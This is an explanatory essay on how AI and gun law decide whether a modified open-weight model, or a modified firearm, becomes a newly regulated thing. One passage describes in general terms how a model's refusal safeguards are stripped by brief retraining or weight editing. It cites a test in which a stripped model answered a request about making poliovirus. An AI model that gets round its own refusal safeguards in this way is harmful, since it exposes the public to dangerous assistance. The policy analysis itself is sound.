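# When Modifying an Open-Weight AI Model Creates a Newly Regulated System

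## Open-weight models, the ways they are changed, and the legal question

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, a program adjusts them a little at a time until the model's output fits the training data. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open-weight model up to then (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*).

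A company that keeps its weights private, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their leading models, sells access over the internet. The customer sends in text and gets text back, and the company can watch for misuse, update the model or cut the customer off. A company that publishes its weights gives up that control. Anyone who has the weights can run the model unobserved on their own machines and change any number in the file. Businesses like running open-weight models themselves because it is cheap and their data stays on their own servers.

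Release is also permanent, because people copy a published file within minutes and the developer has no control over the copies. Developers cannot patch them or enforce safeguards on the people who hold them, as Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) point out in *Untangling AI Openness*. Even the companies that signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restrictions, concede that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. A government can still make copies harder to get. Most users need a hosting site such as Hugging Face, or rented servers from a company like Amazon or Google, and MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that a US ban could reach those services. A ban would reduce the number of users but would not recover the copies already made.

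### How people change a model

The company that trained and released a model is its original developer. Anyone who changes it afterwards is a modifier (a "downstream modifier" in European Union texts). Modifiers can use several methods, ranging roughly from cheap to expensive.

Scaffolding is software around the model that gives it tools or memory, calls it repeatedly, or coordinates several copies of it. A law firm might connect a model to a search engine over its own files and let it search repeatedly until it has enough information to draft a memo. The firm pays for programming and for running the model but does no training, so the weights stay as the original developer published them.

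Removing safeguards does alter the weights. Developers train most models to refuse certain requests, and a modifier can undo that training by briefly training the model on examples of compliance, or by finding the internal pattern associated with refusal and editing the weights to cancel it. In some cases this takes minutes. MacCarthy describes a test in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model without its guardrails how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy does not say whether the answer would have worked in a laboratory, so the example is evidence only that the model had lost its refusals.

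Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data or tasks, and it changes the weights. In a light case, a hospital might train a model on a few thousand of its own discharge letters so that its drafts follow the house format. To save money, many modifiers freeze the original weights and train only an adapter, a small add-on file of weights. In a common design, the add-on for each large grid of weights is the product of two thin grids. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers, while two thin grids, one of 4,096 by 8 and one of 8 by 4,096, hold a total of 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many. When the model runs, the software adds their product to the original grid, so the weights in use differ from the published ones even though the published file is unchanged. Someone who posts only the adapter has published a part that does nothing by itself, and firearms law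 deals with a similar situation when gun parts are sold separately.

Heavy continued training is fine-tuning on a much larger scale. A company might take a model that writes poor Finnish and train it on billions of words of Finnish text, adjusting every weight. This takes many specialised chips and can cost millions of dollars.

Distillation uses one model's outputs to train another. A company might put a million questions to a large model, save the answers and train a smaller model on them. The smaller model learns behaviour from the large model's answers, so the large model's weights do not change and need not be copied. Distillation therefore also works on closed models, through ordinary paid access. It comes last here because the company also has to supply a second model, but distilling into a small model can cost less than heavy continued training of a big one.

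Any of these methods can make a model more dangerous. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes two ways this can happen. The modifier can improve the model's capabilities or weaken the original developer's safety features. Neither requires bad intent. For example, a modifier who makes a model better at finding software flaws in order to repair them also makes it better at finding flaws to exploit.

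### Training compute

Many AI laws measure training by compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. For most language models a rule of thumb gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that software splits text into. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model uses about two (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction, and the training program uses about four more to work out how to correct the model. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹², or 6 × 10²² FLOP. Fine-tuning all of that model's weights on 10 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, one hundred-thousandth as much.

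Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for these the formula counts only the active parameters. Kimi K3 has 896 blocks of parameters called experts and sends each token through 16 of them, according to Moonshot's specifications as given in 凤凰网's *中国AI放大招后，美政府被曝要下黑手* (2026), a Chinese news report. If all 2.8 trillion parameters were in the experts, one in 56, or about 50 billion, would be active at a time. The actual figure is somewhat higher because some layers process every token. Using the full 2.8 trillion in the formula would overstate the compute many times over.

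Legislators like training compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts and document it afterwards. But it is an incomplete measure of how much a model has been changed. Scaffolding adds no training compute, and removing safeguards adds very little. The figure for a distilled model leaves out the compute used to train the model whose answers it learned from.

### The legal question

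A law on AI has to define which models and systems it covers ("covered systems"), and it gives someone duties for them, such as testing a model before release or reporting accidents. When a modifier changes an open-weight model, a court or regulator has to decide whether the result is a new covered system or still the old one. It then has to decide who has the duties, which could be the modifier, the original developer, both or nobody.

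A modified model can count as a new system even when the person who modified it cannot meet the obligations that follow. Suppose a hobbyist strips the safeguards from a large model and posts the result under a pseudonym. A regulator might well call the stripped version a new system, but the hobbyist has no means of testing it and may be impossible to find. The original developer can test it and is easy to find, but did not make the change and cannot recall the file. Williams and colleagues see the same difficulty in ordinary commerce, where modifiers often know too little about the underlying model to judge the effects of their changes, and original developers cannot foresee every change.

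Williams and colleagues describe three ways a government can respond. It can regulate modifiers directly, which targets the people who make the change but may burden a very large and varied group, many of them harmless. It can require original developers to guard against later changes, for instance by limiting what customers may modify. Or it can pass no new rules, clarify how existing liability law applies and publish voluntary guidance. They prefer to combine guidance with duties on original developers, and would regulate modifiers only where modifications could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Duties on original developers are weaker for open-weight models, because a developer that has published its weights has no customer relationship through which to limit changes and can act only before release. Duties that continue after release may amount to a ban on release. Nobel and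 colleagues make that criticism of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

It also matters whether a change is made to the model or to the system around it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as trained parameters and their architecture (the structure that connects them), and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface. Under these definitions, fine-tuning changes the model, while scaffolding changes only the system. The EU's AI Act gives model providers and system providers different duties, so two developers who add the same new ability, one by fine-tuning and the other by scaffolding, may face different rules. These definitions are a proposal. Sun and colleagues screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that existing usage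 is inconsistent about the line between model and system. A Chinese court has already had to draw that line in a case about AlienChat, a chatbot application. The court convicted the application's developers of producing obscene material but did not blame the maker of the underlying model, because components the developers had added led the model to produce the material.

### The dispute of July 2026

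These questions became urgent in Washington after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model came close to the best American ones, and White House officials said that Moonshot had built it by distilling Anthropic's most powerful model, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump under Pressure from All Sides over Chinese AI Surge* (2026). On 20 July Axios reported that the Trump administration was again weighing ways to discourage the use of Chinese models. The options officials had considered during the previous year included putting Chinese laboratories on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which, as *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) explains, would have blocked American access to their technology without a licence. Another was an executive order that would have let US companies use Chinese models only if the companies guaranteed security and accepted liability for data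 leaks.

Industry replied on 24 July in the open letter, asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and defending distillation as a normal technique. By 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories, including OpenAI and Google. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He asked for tighter control of chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

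The open-weight side has won most of what it wanted so far. Over the summer the administration told developers that it would leave open-weight models out of its voluntary safety tests (AsiaOne, *Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront in Washington*, 2026). By October it had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Milder pressure has continued. In November two Republican committee chairs in the House asked for a ban on Chinese open-weight models in federal agencies and among their contractors. Officials were also discussing a rule that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese models. One company that uses them is Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms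 to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026).

Each of these measures would need a rule for modified models. If an American company trains Qwen heavily on its own data and sells the result under its own name, officials have to decide whether its customers are using a Chinese model. Safety tests raise the same problem. MacCarthy wants the government to test open models, and he considers the objection that bad actors will use an untested version with the safeguards removed. He replies that people can defeat the safeguards on closed models too, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. That is a fair argument for testing the original, but it does not settle whether the stripped version should count as a new model that needs its own test.

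### Four kinds of test, and the comparison with guns

Lawmakers can use four kinds of test to decide whether a change creates a newly regulated system. An input test depends on what went into the change, such as compute or money; the EU applies one to modified models. A functional test depends on what the resulting system does. It might cover any model that can break into a computer network without human help, regardless of how the model gained that ability. A convertibility test depends on how easily someone could make a system do what the law regulates, so a model that still refuses dangerous requests might be covered if someone could remove the refusals in an afternoon. A purpose test depends on what the maker designed or intended the system for, and the evidence might include advertising or the choice of training data.

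American firearms law has relied on the last three for decades. The National Firearms Act of 1934 taxes and requires registration of a short list of weapons that Congress considered especially dangerous, including machineguns, short-barrelled shotguns and silencers. The Gun Control Act of 1968 covers ordinary guns. It requires licences for commercial makers and dealers, requires serial numbers, and bars some people, such as those with felony convictions, from having guns. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), part of the Justice Department, applies both acts and classifies particular devices under them. The 1968 act's main definition of a firearm covers a weapon that will expel a projectile by the action of an explosive, is designed to do so, or can readily be converted to do so. Function, purpose or convertibility alone is therefore enough to meet the definition.

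Such wording determines whether someone has committed a crime. Possessing an unregistered machinegun carries up to ten years in prison, but most adults in most states can legally possess a semi-automatic rifle that looks almost the same. The difference may be one small part that an owner can install at home. Owners need to know beforehand whether their weapon is legal, and disputes over a few words of these statutes have reached the Supreme Court.

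AI law has almost no case law of this kind, so gun law is a useful comparison. Guns and open-weight models both pass from a maker to strangers who can change them cheaply and in private, and in both fields people trade in parts that do nothing alone. MacCarthy also compares the two, but on enforcement, arguing that gun bans have improved public safety even though some criminals ignore them. The comparison here concerns legal definitions, and it has weak points. An examiner can fire a gun and count the shots, but a model's abilities vary with the instructions and tools a user gives it. Adapters can also be copied for free, while each gun part costs something to make. Finally, the penalties under AI statutes are mostly fines, so courts may tolerate vaguer wording than they would where prison is at stake. How much of the comparison holds has to be tested dispute by dispute, and the best-known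 dispute concerns a replacement rifle stock.

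## Bump stocks: what counts as one function of a trigger

A bump stock replaces the part of a semi-automatic rifle that rests against the shooter's shoulder, and lets the rifle fire almost as fast as a machinegun. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether a rifle with a bump stock is a machinegun under federal law. The justices agreed on how the device works but split six to three over whether to count the movements of the trigger or the actions of the person firing.

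### The definition and the device

The definition dates from the National Firearms Act of 1934, and Congress has left its core alone since. A machinegun is a weapon that fires:

1. more than one shot,
2. automatically,
3. without manual reloading, and
4. "by a single function of the trigger".

A weapon qualifies if it "shoots, is designed to shoot, or can be readily restored to shoot" in this way, so the definition covers function, purpose and a form of convertibility. It also covers the frame or receiver (the gun's main body) and, in a separate clause, parts made to convert a weapon into a machinegun. Since 1986, federal law has barred private citizens from owning any machinegun not registered before 19 May of that year.

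A semi-automatic rifle loads the next cartridge by itself after each shot, but the shooter has to release the trigger and press it again to fire. Some shooters speed this up by bump firing. They hold the trigger finger still while the recoil pushes the rifle back, away from the finger. With the other hand they push the rifle forward, so the trigger runs into the finger and the rifle fires again. A bump stock makes this much easier, because the rifle slides back and forth inside it and a ledge keeps the finger in place.

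Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent compares rates of fire. An ordinary person with an AR-15, a common semi-automatic rifle, fires about 60 rounds a minute, and a professional sport shooter fires up to 180. With a bump stock, the rifle fires 400 to 800 rounds a minute. The M16, the military's automatic rifle, fires 700 to 950.

### ATF's letters and the 2018 rule

ATF had not always treated bump stocks alike. In 2006 it classified one with an internal spring, the Akins Accelerator, as a machinegun, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision. Other bump stocks had no spring, so the shooter had to push the rifle forward by hand. Between 2008 and 2017 ATF concluded in a series of letters that these were not machineguns. Melissa Anderson and Jonathan Jacobs, two ATF lawyers, recount this history in a Department of Justice journal (2024). They write that ATF accepted that such a rifle fired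 repeatedly from a single pull of the trigger, but did not consider the firing automatic, because the shooter had to keep pushing. In an April 2017 letter that the Supreme Court later quoted, ATF also gave a different reason, that each shot had its own trigger function.

In October 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas used rifles with bump stocks to fire hundreds of rounds into a concert crowd within minutes, killing 58 people and wounding more than 500. Members of Congress proposed bans within days, but none passed. President Trump then told the Justice Department to propose a ban by regulation. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who supported a ban, warned that ATF had no power to impose one and that only legislation would work.

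ATF's rule, issued in December 2018, defined "single function of the trigger" as a single pull "and analogous motions". It included analogous motions because some machineguns of the 1930s fired at the push of a button or the turn of a crank. The rule defined "automatically" as the result of a "self-acting or self-regulating mechanism", and it added a sentence classifying bump stocks as machineguns. Owners had 90 days to destroy or surrender their bump stocks or face prosecution. They surrendered about 965, although ATF had estimated production at some 62,000 a year. Owners could also destroy them at home, so nobody knows how many complied.

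Michael Cargill surrendered two bump stocks under protest and sued. He lost before a trial judge and a panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, and then won before the full court. Most of its judges thought the definition was at best unclear, and they applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve an unclear criminal law in favour of the accused. The federal appeals court in Washington had upheld the bump-stock rule, so the Supreme Court took the case.

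### The majority's two steps

Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, began by interpreting "single function of the trigger" as the way the trigger sets off the firing mechanism, which on an ordinary rifle is a physical movement. When the trigger of a semi-automatic rifle moves back, it releases one shot, and an internal catch blocks the next shot until the trigger moves forward again. A bump stock does not change this mechanism. The trigger still moves back and forth once for every shot, only faster, and Thomas compared the effect to a shooter with an extremely quick finger.

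ATF had argued that only the first pull counts, because after it the shooter merely holds a finger still and pushes the rifle forward. But ATF conceded that a shooter can also start firing by pushing the rifle forward onto the finger, and that this is one of the "analogous motions" in its own definition. Thomas reasoned that every later bump is then a function of the trigger too. ATF answered that the motion counts only when it begins a burst of fire, but the definition doesn't mention where a burst begins or ends.

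He also accused ATF and the dissent of contradicting themselves. They agreed that an ordinary semi-automatic rifle is not a machinegun, but people can bump fire one by hand. If one pull plus steady forward pressure counts as a single function of the trigger, that rifle also fires many shots by a single function, and millions of legal rifles would become machineguns.

The second step concerned the word "automatically". Thomas wrote that even if the whole burst counted as one function of the trigger, that function alone would not produce it. The shooter also has to keep pushing the rifle forward with the other hand, and the rifle stops firing if the push is too weak or too strong. ATF objected that a machinegun also needs constant pressure, since the shooter has to hold the trigger down. Thomas replied that holding the trigger down makes the trigger function, while pushing on the front of the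 rifle is an additional action. He pointed to the Ithaca Model 37, an old pump-action shotgun that fires each time the user works the pump while holding the trigger down. ATF had long accepted that this shotgun does not fire automatically, because the user pumps it by hand.

Finally, ATF argued that this reading would make the law easy to evade. The majority answered that a law can be narrower than its purpose and still be useful, since this one still covers all traditional machineguns. It added that Congress could have written a rate of fire into the definition. Justice Samuel Alito, who joined the majority, conceded that the Congress of 1934 would have seen no material difference between a machinegun and a rifle with a bump stock. But he wrote that the text was clear and that Congress could amend the law.

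### The dissent's answer

Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, read "a single function of the trigger" as one act by the shooter that starts the firing. After a single pull, a person with an M16 keeps firing by pressing backward on the trigger, and a person with a bump stock does so by pressing forward on the rifle. Both get continuous fire from one act, and she saw no common-sense difference between them.

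She had good historical evidence. The president of the National Rifle Association proposed the phrase "function of the trigger" at a congressional hearing in 1934, and he used it interchangeably with "a single pull." The House and Senate reports on the bill also described a single pull. When a justice asked Cargill's lawyer for evidence that people in 1934 understood the phrase to mean the gun's internal mechanics, the lawyer had none.

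On the meaning of "automatically", Sotomayor argued that someone who wants to keep firing after the first shot must reload and pull the trigger again. A semi-automatic rifle already does the reloading, and adding a bump stock takes over the repeated trigger pulls. She answered the charge of contradiction the same way. A person who bump fires by hand has to control the recoil, finger position and the rifle's forward motion through strength and skill, while a bump stock does most of that for the shooter.

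### Testing the two readings

Sotomayor's answer on hand bump firing is better than the majority acknowledged. But bump firing by hand begins with one act, as firing with a bump stock does, so her reading of "single function" cannot distinguish the two. She has to rely on the word "automatically" for that, and she applies it according to how much of the work the device takes over. Her reading is coherent, but it makes the boundary a matter of degree, and a manufacturer whose device did slightly less could argue anew that it was not a machinegun. ATF itself drew a line of this kind for a decade, between bump stocks with springs and those without.

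The majority's second step looks weaker than its first. The distinction between pressing on the trigger and pressing on the rifle follows the wording, but it is hard to see a reason to regulate on that basis. The distinction also disappears when a spring does the pushing, as in the Akins Accelerator. Only the first step could then exclude the device from the definition, and it seems to, because the trigger still moves once per shot. The majority's count would therefore legalise a device that ATF banned in 2006. The Court avoided this point by noting that bump stocks with springs were not before it.

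A judge must also decide which part is the trigger before counting its movements. In 2003 the Fifth Circuit held that a rifle was a machinegun because its owner had added a motor that worked the original trigger repeatedly when he pressed a switch. The original trigger moved for every shot, so the result fits the majority's reading only if the switch counts as the trigger. Cargill's lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that some devices would raise this question.

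A court could avoid both problems by looking at how fast the gun fires, and the firing rate of a rifle with a bump stock overlaps with that of an M16. But Congress set no threshold for rate of fire, and the rate depends on the shooter as well as the gun. The same unmodified rifle fires 60 rounds a minute for one person and 180 for another, and even faster for someone who can bump fire by hand.

The majority's reading fits the wording better, because the text refers to a function of the trigger and not of the shooter. But the dissent is more convincing about what Congress was trying to control, and Alito came close to saying so.

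### Forced reset triggers

Another product, the forced reset trigger, was already on sale. It is a replacement trigger that the rifle's mechanism pushes forward after each shot. If the shooter keeps pulling, the trigger moves back and fires again. In 2021 ATF classified the best-known version, Rare Breed Triggers' FRT-15, as a machinegun. The government sued the company in New York in January 2023. According to ATF's summary of the case, the FRT-15 was designed and intended to convert rifles into machineguns and was therefore a machinegun by itself. In September Judge Nina Morrison found that the government was likely to win and barred further sales. She wrote that the company had put tens of thousands of customers at risk of prosecution (Associated Press, 2023).

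About a month later a federal judge in Texas, Reed O'Connor, ruled the other way in a suit by gun owners. He confirmed his view after *Cargill*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2024). The same experts had testified in both courts, and in Texas the parties agreed that the trigger moves for every round and that the gun malfunctions if the shooter holds the trigger all the way back. O'Connor held that only the trigger's movement matters, regardless of what the finger is doing, so a forced reset trigger fires one shot per function.

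The three possible counts classify the same guns differently:

| | Ordinary semi-automatic rifle | With a bump stock | With a forced reset trigger | M16 on automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shots per movement of the trigger | 1 | 1 | 1 | Many |
| Shots per starting act by the shooter | 1 | Many | Many | Many |
| Rounds per minute | About 60 (up to 180 for a professional) | 400–800 | Hundreds | 700–950 |

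The government appealed the Texas ruling, and 27 states backed the gun owners in the West Virginia Attorney General's *Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2024). The appeals courts never settled the question, because the Trump administration ended the litigation in May 2025. Under the terms the Department of Justice (2025) announced, Rare Breed promised not to develop forced reset triggers for pistols and to enforce its patents against copies that could threaten public safety. The government thus used a contract to obtain a limit on pistols that the statute, on O'Connor's reading, does not contain, since a forced reset trigger in a pistol would still fire one shot per movement of the trigger.

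In return, the government promised to stop treating the FRT-15 and a similar model as machineguns and to return those it had seized. The promise does not cover other conversion devices, according to ATF's *Rare Breed Triggers' FRT-15s and Wide-Open Triggers (WOTs) Return*. A group of mostly Democratic-led states sued in June 2025 to keep the triggers out of their states. They dropped the case in April 2026, according to the State of New Jersey's *Notice of Voluntary Dismissal* (2026), after ATF committed not to return any to 14 states and the District of Columbia. Owners who take one into a place that bans it still risk prosecution under state law.

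### After *Cargill*: the rules, Congress and the courts

ATF brought its regulations into line on 6 May 2026. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) deletes the two sentences from 2018, one defining the key terms and one naming bump stocks. This restores the earlier text, except that the arms import rules keep the statute's wording in place of an older phrase about "a single pull of the trigger". ATF estimated that renewed sales would be worth at least $20 million a year. The notice does not decide whether bump stocks with springs are legal, which the Supreme Court also left open. ATF will rely on the statute and court decisions.

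Congress has not taken up Alito's suggestion. In May 2026 ATF was still quoting the definition that the Court had interpreted two years earlier. Some states ban bump stocks under their own laws, which *Cargill* did not affect. A federal judge has held large parts of the 1934 act unconstitutional (CBS News, *DOJ says it won't enforce provisions of 1934 firearms law*, 2026). In October 2026 the Justice Department said it would stop broadly enforcing registration for silencers, short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, and certain other guns (Williams, *Justice Department eases federal registration requirements for silencers, short-barreled rifles*, 2026). The ban on owning machineguns is in the separate 1986 law, which borrows the 1934 definition, so the meaning of "single function" still affects which guns are banned.

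Agencies also lost an advantage in such disputes when the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, two weeks after *Cargill*. Under that practice, named after the 1984 case that established it, federal judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. O'Connor noted that ATF could no longer claim this deference, though he thought the definition was clear enough that deference would not have helped.

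An agency classifying modified AI models under a vague federal definition would face the same difficulty. Congress can still expressly authorise an agency to set a threshold, and judges then check whether the agency stayed within its authority. But if Congress leaves the wording unclear, it can no longer expect judges to accept the agency's interpretation. An agency that reverses itself after a disaster is in an even worse position, because opponents will quote its old letters, as the majority did in *Cargill*.

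### The unit for AI models

The machinegun definition has much of what people want from a functional test, because it is short and describes something an examiner can check. Yet judges who agreed on every mechanical fact disagreed about what counts as one function of the trigger, and companies sold products that fell just outside one reading of the definition. Sotomayor quoted a website that advertised bump stocks as "the closest you can get to full auto and still be legal".

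The same choice arises with a law that covers any AI model able to break into a computer network without human help. Suppose an open-weight model can find weaknesses in a network but loses track halfway through an attack, and a modifier adds scaffolding that keeps notes so the model can finish. If the unit is the weights, nothing has changed. If the unit is the running system, the modifier has made something new. If the unit is the outcome, the original model might already have qualified, because a skilled person could have kept the notes by hand and got the same result. The majority raised a similar objection when it pointed out that a shooter can bump fire by hand.

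The words "without human help" would also be open to dispute. If a person has to press a key to approve each step, the modifier can argue that the system does not act alone, much as a rifle with a bump stock does not keep firing unless the shooter keeps pushing. Legislators have to decide whether they are testing the weights, the running system or the outcome before they can say how much human input takes a system outside the definition.

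## Gun kits: when unfinished parts already count as a gun

The rifles in *Cargill* all worked, and the judges argued about how they fired. Gun kits raise the earlier question of whether a box of parts is already a gun. The parts cannot fire anything as sold, but the buyer may be able to turn them into a working pistol in half an hour. The answer depends largely on a convertibility test in the Gun Control Act of 1968.

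### The definition, and products that stop just short of it

The act's main definition of a "firearm" includes a weapon that "may readily be converted to" fire, and it expressly counts starter guns, which fire blanks at sporting events, as weapons. The act also covers silencers, destructive devices such as grenades, and the frame or receiver of any covered weapon. Because a frame or receiver counts as a firearm by itself, a dealer who sells one generally has to run a background check on the buyer, while selling an ordinary barrel or trigger requires no check. A 1938 law had covered every part of a gun, but Congress narrowed the list in 1968.

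Hardly anyone could build a reliable gun at home in 1968, because milling equipment cost too much. Reinforced plastics and 3D printing changed that, according to the Supreme Court's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the leading case on gun kits. Companies began selling nearly finished frames, and kits with the other parts needed for a complete gun. Some sellers argued that these were not firearms, so they sold them without licences, background checks, sales records or serial numbers. Both hobbyists and criminals bought them. Police forces asked the federal government to trace about 1,600 of these "ghost guns" in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. The government said it almost always failed to trace their owners.

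### ATF's 2022 rule and the meaning of "readily"

ATF responded in 2022 with a rule that has two main parts. The first treats a kit as a firearm if its maker designed it to become a working gun, or if someone can readily complete, assemble or convert it into one. The second applies the same wording to frames and receivers, so an unfinished frame counts as a frame if someone can readily finish it. The object must at least be "clearly identifiable" as an unfinished part of a weapon, so a plain block of metal does not count.

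Under the regulation, a process is "readily" done if it is fairly quick, easy and efficient, even if a quicker or easier way exists. The regulation lists eight factors for judging this: time, ease, expertise, equipment, availability of parts, expense, scope (how much of the object has to change) and feasibility (whether the work would damage the object or make it malfunction). ATF can consider other factors too, as TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026) points out. It can also consider what the seller supplies with an unfinished frame, including instructions, advertising and jigs (guides that show where to drill).

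ATF anticipated the complaint that "readily" is too vague for a law with criminal penalties. It answered that the word had long been part of the machinegun definition and that courts had repeatedly upheld it there.

### *Bondi v. VanDerStok*

Manufacturers and home gunsmiths sued before ATF could enforce the rule. Reed O'Connor, a judge in Texas, struck it down. The Fifth Circuit largely agreed, holding that no kit can be a weapon, however complete. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 7–2 on 26 March 2025.

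Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion focused on one product, Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit, which contains every component of a semi-automatic pistol similar to a Glock. In an ATF test, someone who had never seen the kit built the pistol in 21 minutes with common tools and instructions from YouTube.

Gorsuch first had to show that the kit is a "weapon", since only a weapon can meet the convertibility test. He argued that "weapon" is an artifact noun, a word for a thing people make. People identify such things mainly by their intended function, so they often use the word before the thing is finished. A novelist may call a draft her novel, and an IKEA customer may call a box of boards a table. A rifle taken apart for cleaning is still a weapon, and Gorsuch thought an ordinary speaker could say the same of a complete kit whose name makes its purpose clear.

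He then used the starter gun to decide what counts as "readily". A starter gun has a blocked barrel, so it cannot fire bullets, and its maker did not design it to. It can count as a firearm only because someone can readily convert it. An earlier court had found that a person without special knowledge could do this in less than an hour with an ordinary power tool. The Polymer80 kit takes no more time or skill, so it is also readily convertible. This comparison is the most useful part of the opinion for anyone drafting a convertibility test, because it defines a vague word by reference to a known object that an examiner can test.

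Gorsuch's example of an unfinished frame was a Polymer80 product that differs from a finished frame mainly by some plastic tabs and a few undrilled holes. A novice can finish it in minutes. ATF had treated some unfinished frames as firearms for decades, and the challengers conceded that they did not object to that earlier practice. Gorsuch wrote that this concession nearly defeated their case.

The ruling is narrower than the vote suggests. The challengers had attacked the rule as a whole, before ATF had applied it to anyone, and the Court took it as agreed that such a challenge fails if the rule is valid for at least some products. Halbrook (2025), in *Supreme Court Decides VanDerStok*, stresses that the Court therefore gave no opinion on particular items. Gorsuch acknowledged that a kit can be too incomplete to be a weapon, just as a heap of sand stops being a heap if enough grains are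 removed. He left open where that point lies and how much weight ATF may give to jigs and instructions.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority but worried about honest sellers who cannot tell whether their product counts as a gun. He was partly reassured that the act requires most of these violations to be wilful, meaning that the seller knew the conduct was illegal. Justice Sotomayor answered that a seller in doubt can send the product to ATF and ask whether it counts.

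### The dissents

Justice Thomas denied that the kits are weapons, because nobody can fight with unfinished parts. His stronger argument was that Congress put "readily be converted" in the clause on weapons but not in the clause on frames. ATF itself had told a New York court in January 2021 that this omission mattered. Thomas also reproduced two ATF pictures of the same unfinished receiver, one of them with a jig and drill bits beside it. Under the rule, only the receiver with the tools is a firearm.

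The majority is more convincing than the dissenters on complete kits. Its argument on frames depends more on ATF's past practice and the challengers' concession, and a future challenger could refuse to make that concession.

Justice Alito agreed that the rule was valid for products as nearly complete as Polymer80's. He dissented because he was not convinced that a few valid applications should be enough to uphold a rule, a question the two sides had barely argued.

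### The rule since 2025

The case went back to O'Connor. Defense Distributed, which sells unfinished frames, and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, pressed constitutional claims that the Supreme Court had not considered. The Trump administration continued to defend the rule. In August 2026 O'Connor held that its provisions on kits and frames violate the right to bear arms and are too vague to enforce. *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional*, by Josh C, quotes O'Connor's complaint that applying the eight factors comes down to "guesswork and intuition" because the rule does not weight them or set a threshold.

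O'Connor barred enforcement only against the company, the foundation and the foundation's members, and only for four of the company's products. All3DP's *What This Week’s Texas Ruling Means for New York’s 3D Printer Gun* explains that the rule still applies to everyone else and that state laws are unaffected. Everytown Law, which supports gun control, expected an appeal.

A higher court may well disagree with O'Connor, because judges have long accepted the word "readily" in the machinegun definition. But his objection to the factors would apply equally to a list of factors for AI models. An AI developer could not rely on the right to bear arms but could invoke the constitutional rule against vague laws, which protects anyone who faces a penalty.

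### *Thompson/Center Arms*: parts with a lawful use

The Polymer80 kit makes only a pistol. In *United States v. Thompson/Center Arms Co.* (1992), the Supreme Court considered a set of parts from which the owner could build either a lightly regulated gun or a heavily regulated one.

Thompson/Center sold a pistol called the Contender and, briefly in 1985, a kit with a shoulder stock and a 21-inch barrel. Fitting both parts made an ordinary rifle, but fitting the stock and keeping the pistol's 10-inch barrel made a short-barrelled rifle, which fell under the National Firearms Act of 1934. (The Justice Department let another Texas ruling against the act's enforcement take effect in August 2026, two months before it eased registration for such rifles, according to Deese (2026), in *DOJ letting Texas gun ruling take effect leaves 2A activists hopeful*.) ATF said that anyone who sold the pistol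 and kit together had made a short-barrelled rifle and owed a $200 tax. The company paid the tax on one set and sued for a refund.

Justice David Souter wrote the main opinion, which only two other justices joined. The text, available from FindLaw, distinguishes three situations:

- If the parts can be assembled only into a regulated gun, the seller has made that gun, even if the parts are still in the box.
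- If the seller adds parts to an ordinary gun, and those parts have no use with it except to turn it into a regulated one, the seller has also made a regulated gun. An earlier court had ruled this way on a carbine sold with everything needed to convert it into a machinegun.
- If the set has an obvious lawful use, as Thompson/Center's did for someone who wanted both a pistol and an ordinary rifle, the statute does not give a clear answer.

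Souter resolved the doubt in the company's favour under the rule of lenity. This was a tax case, but the same definition applied in criminal cases, where a person could get ten years in prison without knowing that the conduct was illegal. He thought it unfair to expose someone to that risk when the ordinary methods of interpretation could not make the text clear. Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Thomas, supplied the other two votes on a broader ground. He doubted that unassembled parts could be a rifle at all, because the definition of rifles, unlike those of machineguns and silencers, does not mention combinations of parts. The four dissenters would have applied the definition to any set of parts sufficient to build the regulated gun.

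The company had a stronger case because its customers had a good reason to want the parts. Ease of conversion did not decide the case. An owner could build the lawful rifle in a few minutes and the short-barreled one even faster, because the short barrel was already on the pistol.

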